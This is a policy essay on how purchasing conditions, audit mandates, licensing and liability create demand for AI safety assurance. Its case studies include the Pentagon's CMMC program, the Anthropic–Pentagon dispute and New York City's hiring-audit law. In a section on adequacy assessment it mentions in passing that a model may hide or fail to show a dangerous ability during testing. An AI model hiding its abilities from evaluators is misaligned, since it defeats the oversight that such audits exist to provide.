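# Testing, licensing, procurement and liability rules as incentives to build AI safety expertise and independent assurance

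## How can a rule create jobs in AI safety and auditing?

AI assurance is evidence from testing, audit or certification that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard. The people who produce it include safety staff inside AI companies, staff at outside laboratories that test models, and outside auditors who read a company's records and interview its employees. The field is young, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a British study of the people who work in it, described it as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

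A government that wants more AI safety and auditing work can hire its own testers. It can also write a rule that denies companies something they want unless they show that somebody competent has checked their system. The companies then pay for the checking.

### From a rule to a job

A rule can create jobs by making something valuable, such as a contract, a product release or protection in court, depend on evidence of safety. Companies then hire staff to produce the evidence or buy it from a specialist firm. If they need fresh evidence for every release or every year, the specialist firm can count on the income. It can then afford to train people, and a young engineer or accountant can sensibly choose the work as a career. This improves safety only if the evidence also reaches the people who build the system, and they fix the faults found in testing or design the next version to pass.

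A testing requirement can easily fail to create AI safety jobs. For example, a state health department might want to buy a chatbot that advises callers whether to go to the hospital, and require an independent report that it recognizes emergencies. If the department hurriedly signs with a vendor who promises the report later, a rival who paid for testing has wasted the money and will not do so again. If the tender requires only a "suitably safe" product, no test result can disqualify a product, and vendors will buy the cheapest report. A tester might write forty pages on the vendor's policies without ever describing a heart attack to the chatbot, which would meet the requirement without improving the product. And if nobody available understands both emergency medicine and language model testing, either the purchase is delayed or a general consultancy signs the report anyway.

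These failures make each other worse. People cannot easily train for a job that nobody has defined. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found this problem in Britain, where technical standards for AI were still developing and it was unclear what mix of skills assurance workers needed. The number of jobs also doesn't show whether a rule is working, because it includes jobs like writing the forty pages.

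There is some evidence for the separate links. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, traces demand for independent assurance to regulation, liability or market expectations. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI, in which two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release and the developers dealt with them. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a system, but weaker evidence about private auditors working under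 a legal mandate, who have different incentives and may get less access.

### Four instruments

Under a procurement condition, a government agency refuses to award, renew or pay for a contract until the supplier meets a requirement. Companies can avoid the requirement by not selling to the government, so the condition's force depends on how much they want the business. Agencies may also need evidence of compliance for their own purposes. Researchers at Imperial College London found that British defense and security bodies look for outside testers partly because they lack skilled staff and want an independent test.

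A testing or audit requirement applies to every company that meets a legal definition, whoever its customers are. The legislature may require the test or audit before a release, once a year or after a serious incident, and a regulator can fine a company that misses it. The company does not need anyone's permission to keep selling unless the law adds a separate approval step. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of certain online platforms and search engines, and US state and federal lawmakers have proposed similar requirements for AI developers.

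Under a licensing rule, a company may not sell or operate until a regulator approves. Medicines agencies regulate new drugs this way. The regulator can also withdraw approval later. Because even a delay means lost sales, the company has a strong reason to submit good evidence. A government can also license or designate private bodies to assess AI developers or systems. These bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

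Liability rules work through the courts, usually after someone has been harmed. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to test its product beforehand and keep the records. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) distinguishes ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, from two alternatives: immunity for companies that take steps such as third-party audits, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. A safe harbor gives legal protection to a company that meets stated conditions, while a liability cap only limits the damages a court can make the company pay. If protection depends on a certificate, the rule directly creates demand for auditors. Ordinary liability creates demand less directly, and hardly any if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the harm it might cause.

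### Who does the checking

Internal safety staff usually know a system best because they can see how the company trained it and are present when engineers make decisions. But they also work for a business that wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead.

Outside evaluators test the model, for example by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. Some are closer to temporary staff than to inspectors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, describes assessors who supply specialist knowledge or extra capacity during busy testing periods and do less to challenge the developer's safety claims.

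An auditor draws on a wider range of material, including documents, logs, interviews and other people's test results, to judge whether the company's statements are true and whether the company meets a standard. How much anyone can rely on that judgment depends on how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

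In their scheme, an audit includes both measuring systems and verifying claims. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, objects to treating these as one activity. To Buck, producing new facts and weighing existing evidence seem to be different skills, so it is not obvious that one organization should do both. The research group METR does the first when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and did the second when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on sabotage risk. This matters for jobs because a law that requires only "an audit" leaves open whether the market will need more people who can attack a model or more who can judge a long technical argument.

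An accreditation body may oversee the auditors by formally recognizing that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial. In Britain this is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government found in 2025 that no UKAS-accredited organization issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

### Compliance and adequacy

Many developers of the most capable models have published a frontier AI framework, which is their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its framework or the law. An adequacy assessment judges whether the measures would be good enough if the company followed them fully.

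Suppose a company promises in its framework that before each release it will spend two days testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor can confirm the two days from the logs. Judging whether two days is enough takes someone who knows the biology and the ways a model can hide or fail to show an ability. If a rule requires only compliance with the framework, a company could pass every audit by promising very little.

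The two kinds of check also employ different people. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues consider the Big Four accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI evaluators as possible reviewers. In their minimal version, a Big Four firm reads documents about how the company plans to govern itself. Their most thorough version adds subject experts and access to technical systems. A law that accepted the minimal version might create a lot of work for accountants but very little for AI safety researchers.

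Adequacy is harder to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close to assessing it by scoring companies' published frameworks against a long list of criteria, but a company with a good framework can still have poor practices. The underlying science is also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. For now, adequacy assessments are likely to depend heavily on expert judgment, and experts can disagree.

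### Would companies do enough without a rule?

The usual argument for these rules is that companies invest too little in safety, partly because other people bear some of the harm. If companies already invested the right amount, the rules would mostly add cost. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the harm to the victim never appears in the developer's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a standard market failure. The same report warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder.

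Customers have no practical way to inspect a large model, so they usually cannot recognize and reward a careful company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a careless developer can then make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Over time, this drives out the firms that spend money on safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of another way that safety spending can fall short. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee and can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model. But each firm bargains separately and keeps part of the saving, so the provider collects only the rest and has too little reason to invest.

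The shortfall can be large. If firms pay a flat subscription on top of running costs and still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carry over to the firms' own tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of that amount.

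The opposing view is that customers and reputation already supply much of the incentive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain the reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, then argue that these incentives may fall short for AI. If buyers know how safe products are and care about it, they avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them, and a company that expects to be in business for years will protect its reputation. Amodei gave an example from AI when he told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a great deal about models not doing anything unpredictable. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads firms that use AI to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, which partly supports this view. But the profit-maximizing level is a low standard, and the model leaves out catastrophic risk.

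Both sides can cite the seat belt as a precedent. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, an article on the institute's study, describes how a Volvo engineer designed the three-point belt in 1959 and the company gave up its patent rights. No law required Volvo to do this, but Britain still passed laws requiring manufacturers to fit belts and, much later, people to wear them.

Separating harm to customers from harm to everyone else resolves much of the dispute. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives the example of UL, an American company that manufacturers pay to test their products. This works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. If a rogue AI model attacks an unrelated company, the model's users aren't the ones harmed, so they don't have that reason to complain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses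 the economics of accidents to reach a similar conclusion, that market forces reinforce liability when a product harms its buyer but do much less about catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favors mandatory insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that remedy. It suggests that customers will pay for people to test whether a chatbot is reliable, but that work on catastrophic risk needs another source of demand.

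Nobody has measured well how large the gap is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that damage to trust and reputation might create stronger incentives than short-term competition suggests. People in the assurance business tend to think the market is not enough. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a 2026 workshop in Glasgow where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. Asked which measures looked most promising for raising demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, more than chose any other measure. Many attendees would have gained from a mandate, so the poll is better evidence of how little work they were getting than of how much assurance the public needs.

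## When do government purchasing conditions change what AI companies invest in?

A supplier will meet a procurement condition if doing so costs less than losing the business. Suppose a software company earns $30 million of its $200 million yearly revenue from government contracts and makes a 20% profit on them, or $6 million a year. It will pay for a new testing requirement that costs $2 million a year, but it will stop selling to the government if the requirement costs $8 million.

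Meeting a purchasing condition can cost a large AI developer more than the profit it makes from government sales. Suppose the government wants better safety testing of a supplier's main product, and the testing costs 1% of the supplier's total revenue. The software company would spend $2 million to protect $6 million in profit. A developer with $10 billion in revenue, 1% of it from government, would spend $100 million to protect $20 million at the same profit margin. It would refuse, even though it sells more than three times as much to the government as the software company does. It could also build a separate, better-tested version for government users and leave everyone else's product unchanged.

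The threat to buy elsewhere also has to be believable. If no rival can do the job, the software company may think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the agency would leave. Its expected loss is then $600,000 a year rather than $6 million, and the $2 million requirement no longer looks worth meeting.

Other customers can give companies more reason to meet government purchasing conditions by asking for the same evidence. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that this happened in cybersecurity. The US government is a major customer of so many large companies that its security framework became a de facto standard for governments and industries worldwide. Members of Congress and industry leaders have therefore cited cybersecurity purchasing as a model for AI.

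### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Since 2017 it has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive government information that cannot be made public, to follow a federal security standard with 110 requirements. For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they met them. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

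The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors met its existing security requirements. For most contractors, the program added no new security requirements, only a duty to show compliance. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the program's three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
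|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, or an accredited private firm if the information is defense related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | A Pentagon team, every three years |

Under the 2024 program rule, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, a contracting officer may not award or extend a contract if the company lacks a current passing result at the required level. Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. In an outside assessment at Level 2, assessors study technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures.

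The assessors have to qualify too. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract to the Pentagon, authorizes the private assessment firms after Pentagon inspectors assess each firm's own network against the same 110 requirements. Individual assessors need a certificate from a separate body, and lead assessors also need at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The Pentagon's inspector general still found weaknesses in how firms gained authorization. According to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, an article from the law firm Wiley, the inspector general recommended verifying assessors' credentials and continuing to check firms after their first approval.

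The Pentagon planned to introduce the assessment requirements in four yearly steps. Self-assessment requirements began appearing in contracts on November 10, 2025. Widespread outside assessment would begin a year later, followed by Level 3 reviews in November 2027 and full coverage in November 2028. The Pentagon hoped this schedule would give contractors time to prepare and the assessment industry time to grow. On July 13, 2026, four months before the second step, it suspended the plan.

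### What certification cost, and whom it employed

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment. About $31,000 would go to the assessment firm, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, paperwork and time. The estimate left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because, as DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon, contractors should already have paid for that under earlier rules.

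In a 2026 news release, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) put the total cost as high as $593,800 per certification, compared with $388,600 for a firm that may assess itself. These figures suggest that the outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the higher total. CSIS similarly argues that some critics of the program confuse the cost of an assessment with the larger cost of fixing a weak network.

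Under either estimate, the cost is hardest to recover for firms that sell little to the Pentagon. Because a certificate lasts three years, a firm with the 20% margin used above needs about $170,000 a year in defense sales to cover the Pentagon's estimate, and nearly $1 million a year to cover the SBA's. A machine shop that makes a few brackets for the Air Force might sensibly give up the work. Newcomers have a further disadvantage because they must pay before winning any contracts, while established contractors may already have compliant networks.

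The promise of a mandate drew people into the work. The table combines GAO's count for December 2025, a March 2026 count from the compliance software company Secureframe's log, *CMMC News 2026* (2026), and August figures from The Cyber AB (2026).

| Date | Authorized assessment firms | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | – |
| March 2026 | 103 | – | 1,074 |
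| August 2026 | over 110 | over 1,100 | about 2,000 |

The number of assessors grew by almost three-quarters in the eight months before the main requirement took effect, but it was still small relative to the likely demand. The SBA counted more than 120,000 small businesses that would have had to comply, though many could have assessed themselves. Between March and August, assessors issued roughly 200 certificates a month. At that pace, assessing one in ten of those businesses would take five years, and the first certificates would expire after three. This estimate is pessimistic because the pace was rising.

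There is no good public count of contractors waiting for an assessment. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reports 110 assessments in progress in February 2026, and the Wiley article describes firms booking months ahead. Firms that wanted to conduct assessments were waiting too. In December 2025, 14 had passed the Pentagon's inspection but lacked authorization, and another 14 were waiting to be inspected. GAO found that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

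### The suspension

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argued that the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also criticized the quality of the evidence, calling the result a "check-the-box point-in-time view" of how a company handles federal data in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*.

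The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* now limits program managers to asking for self-assessments. Contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations and, at the next opportunity, from existing contracts. The 110 cybersecurity requirements still apply, and government inspectors still check selected companies.

The Cyber AB, which depends on the program, replied that the Pentagon had already tried self-assessment without success. It pointed out that about 80% of the assessment firms are themselves small businesses. These firms had invested at the government's invitation, and they cannot charge the cost to defense contracts because they hold none. The Cyber AB doubted that they could survive another long pause.

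More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported suspending the CMMC audit requirements, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued over the pause, alleging that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

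Some demand for certificates continued after the mandate ended because large contractors wanted them too. According to Secureframe's log, L3Harris Missile Solutions had told suppliers to prove certification by July 30, 2026, and Lockheed Martin exempts suppliers with Level 2 status from a further risk survey. The Cyber AB also markets certificates as protection under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that make false claims for government money.

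An agency can drop a purchasing condition much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. The experience of firms that trained CMMC assessors for November 2026 may discourage others from training AI assessors for a future government mandate.

### Did it make contractors more secure?

There is fairly good evidence that outside assessors find problems that contractors miss or hide. Jacob Hill of Summit 7, a cybersecurity firm, told GovCIO Media that government assessors often arrive at scores 100 to 150 points below what a contractor reported, on a scale from −203 to 110. Hill's firm works in this market, but a court settlement supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 a contractor called LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had claimed payment while failing to meet its contracts' security requirements. Government assessors had scored it at −170.

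The Cyber AB had to pass an assessment itself, and it said its earlier self-assessments had lacked rigor. It explained that technical staff had a conflict of interest, because managers could see any fault the staff reported as the staff's own failure. It also said that much of the required documentation did little for its security, and that requiring a second proof of identity at login helped the most.

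The official figures cover certificates, assessors and costs, but not how many thefts the certificates prevented. It would also be hard to separate the effect of an assessment from that of the security work a company did to pass it. A CMMC assessment only checks compliance, so passing one does not mean the required measures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

Leslie Beavers, a former senior Pentagon technology official, told GovCIO Media that a cheaper check could keep companies legally answerable for their self-assessments while the government scans their public-facing systems. Beavers guessed that this would provide 80% or 90% of the confidence needed. A similar approach might suit AI because developers update models far more often than a factory replaces its office network, so a three-year certificate would soon be out of date.

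### What AI purchasing rules ask for

Federal AI purchasing rules require much less outside evidence than CMMC did. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda. M-25-21 requires an agency that uses AI for a high-impact purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit, to test the system beforehand and assess its likely effects. M-25-22 requires agencies that buy AI to seek contract terms that protect government data and let them monitor performance. The agency is responsible for these checks, and the supplier doesn't need a certificate from an independent auditor.

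A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. It carries out a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke AI" by requiring agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The supplier provides documents such as its acceptable use policy and a model card, which is the developer's own description of the model. Agencies may ask for more, but the minimum requirements rely on the supplier's word. The memorandum also shows that a purchasing condition directs money toward whatever the government wants, so a developer could spend heavily on political neutrality without learning anything about whether its model helps people build weapons.

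In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates shared contracts for federal agencies, proposed a standard AI clause. It would require suppliers to use American AI systems, report security incidents, keep government data out of model training and license their systems for any lawful government purpose. Suppliers would promise this by contract, but the draft did not make an independent safety audit a condition of sale.

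California's Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same month, was closer to a safety condition. It gave state officials 120 days to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, and explain how those safeguards work. Vendors would be making these statements about themselves, whereas a CMMC Level 2 certificate came from an accredited assessor after an inspection. The California version would therefore mostly create work for vendors' lawyers and policy staff, unless the state later asked for outside reports to support the statements.

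### The Department of War and Anthropic

A government can also use its purchasing power to press a supplier to remove a safeguard. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

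The Pentagon argued that elected and military leaders, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces use their tools, without a private company having a veto. It also argued that commanders could not rely on a supplier that might object during an operation. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

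On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, which it formally did in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation that the Pentagon had made under a different statute. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

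The contract alone gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. The company put its annualized revenue at about $14 billion that February, so even the full $200 million was less than 2% of a year's sales. The designation was a bigger threat because other defense contractors might have had to stop using Anthropic's models in their military work. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites the confrontation as a sign that federal purchasing can matter a great deal even to a leading AI company. It can, but here the government was using that power to loosen a developer's limits.

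### Can purchasing officials act as regulators?

Critics of regulation by procurement doubt that purchasing officials have the skill for it. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, offers some evidence for this doubt. Its program office wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff to take new training courses within a year of the program's start, or about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had completed that course. Those staff only needed to understand a fixed list of security measures, which is much easier than judging whether a developer has tested a model well enough for dangerous abilities.

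Purchasing officials' incentives are a separate problem. A program manager's job is to obtain something that works, on time and within budget. Under the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the office that wanted the product also chose the security level. Like other customers, purchasing officials have little reason to worry about harm to outsiders. For example, a tax agency gains nothing from finding out whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone attack a hospital.

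CSET's recommendations address the first problem. The government would sort AI systems by risk and require costly audits only for the riskier ones. Third-party auditors would supply skills the government lacks, while officials would keep the final decision and a new center of expertise would supervise the work. The government would also provide mandatory training for its purchasing staff.

These are sensible ideas, though CMMC had versions of most of them and still had problems. Despite its risk tiers, large contractors demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work did not require it, partly because the contractors were unsure what information they might share later. It also had too few third-party auditors, and hardly anyone had taken its voluntary training. An AI program could do better by starting with a small number of high-risk purchases and setting the rules for subcontractors in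 advance.

However, better training would not change purchasing officials' role. If the aim is to protect people outside the contract, someone other than the buyer needs to set the minimum standard. Purchasing officials could then require evidence that a supplier meets it.

### Rewards instead of conditions

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, favors rewarding companies for being safer, an approach called "catalytic regulation." Arbel considers rewards more realistic than mandates while Washington is hostile to regulation. The rewards could also produce the knowledge needed to write later mandates, since nobody yet knows which safety measures a law should require.

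One reward is a tax credit for safety research, which Arbel models on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit led them to direct more of it to that work. Arbel sees the same problem of neglected research in AI, and gives the example of OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had then secured, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%.

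Another measure is a tax credit for customers who use certified AI systems, perhaps 10% of what they pay. It would reach private customers as well as government ones, so it would avoid the weakness shown in the revenue calculation at the start of this section. If half of the $10 billion developer's sales qualified, its customers would receive $500 million a year in credits, compared with the $20 million in profit the developer had at stake in government contracts. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidized efficient products. But taxpayers would have to fund the $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with Arbel's description of these measures as low-cost.

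Arbel also proposes a "charter" for companies that lead on safety, which would give them priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Because the charter would be a preference rather than a condition, a small firm without it could still bid and would be less likely to leave the market the way some defense suppliers did. But the preference would do little when only one company can supply what an agency needs.

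The last group of rewards, which includes a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard, relies on prestige. Arbel points to a federal workplace safety program whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages and are allowed to fly a special flag. Some of that difference may come from selection, since a company with a poor record has little reason to apply.

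The hardest problem with the tax credits is deciding what counts as safety work. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company could present ordinary product development as safety research. Arbel thinks elaborate cheating would be irrational, because the subsidies are modest and getting caught could seriously damage a company's reputation. But even without an elaborate scheme, a company could claim the credit for reliability work it had already planned, and the government would pay for research that would have happened anyway. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose attestation and audits to prevent this, so the credit would need assessors who can tell safety research from product development.

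## Do laws that require audits produce useful audits?

An audit law applies even to companies that don't sell to the government or want its subsidies. New York City has had one since July 2023, covering software that employers use in hiring. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring audits of large AI developers, but those audits do not start until 2028. For now, the New York City law is better evidence of how companies behave when a law requires them to pay for an audit and publish it.

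### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the council that the law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

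The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

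### Employers decided whether the law applied

The department's rules narrowed the law to tools that heavily influence the decision. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

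Suppose two banks buy the same program for ranking resumes. One interviews the fifty highest scorers, so it needs an audit, while the other doesn't need one because it tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as work experience. Each bank decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to report its decision, so applicants and researchers cannot tell which bank the law covers.

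Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), ran into this problem when they tried to measure employers' compliance. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, largely from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They trained 155 students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

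The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it preferred to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

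Some employers avoided the law by giving up the software. One told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described the same reaction among other employers a year later. By then, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions. Dropping a biased tool may help applicants, but it gives auditors no work, and nobody learns whether the tool was biased.

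### What the published audits left out

The published audits had surprisingly good results. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though the researchers could not find out why.

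Employers had a good reason to keep bad results private. A low ratio did not violate Local Law 144, but a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence of discrimination. The fine for a single violation lasting all year was at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer's lawyer could reasonably have advised risking the fine, especially when the city was not fining anyone.

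Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published through early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Many of the audits were also weak tests of bias. Some pooled data from different sources without explaining how, used test data in questionable ways, or measured something other than how employers actually used the tool.

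Missing data was an especially serious problem, because applicants often do not state their race or sex. In the example above, suppose the tool had also rejected ten women who did not state their sex. The women's selection rate would then be 40 out of 110, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.73. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

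More careful auditors could not have fixed all of this. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The city put the duty on employers because it has no authority over software companies based elsewhere.

### The enforcer's own audit

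The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, so the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* recounts that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer.

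The comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 possible violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the methods used, where the department had found one problem. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge the audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more closely and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to search for violators that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the comptroller had found.

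The city has since taken a tougher approach to enforcement. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The low counts from 2023 and 2024 therefore date from a time when employers had little reason to fear the law, and a new count might be higher. But stronger enforcement alone will not close the gap in the law's definition, since an employer can still avoid being covered by giving the score less weight.

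### Illinois's audit law for AI developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 7, 2026. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The Illinois law leaves companies much less room to decide that they are not covered. It requires audits of any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company can dispute those numbers, but it cannot change them by giving its recruiters new instructions. The law also puts the duty on the company that built the model, and that company has the records an auditor needs.

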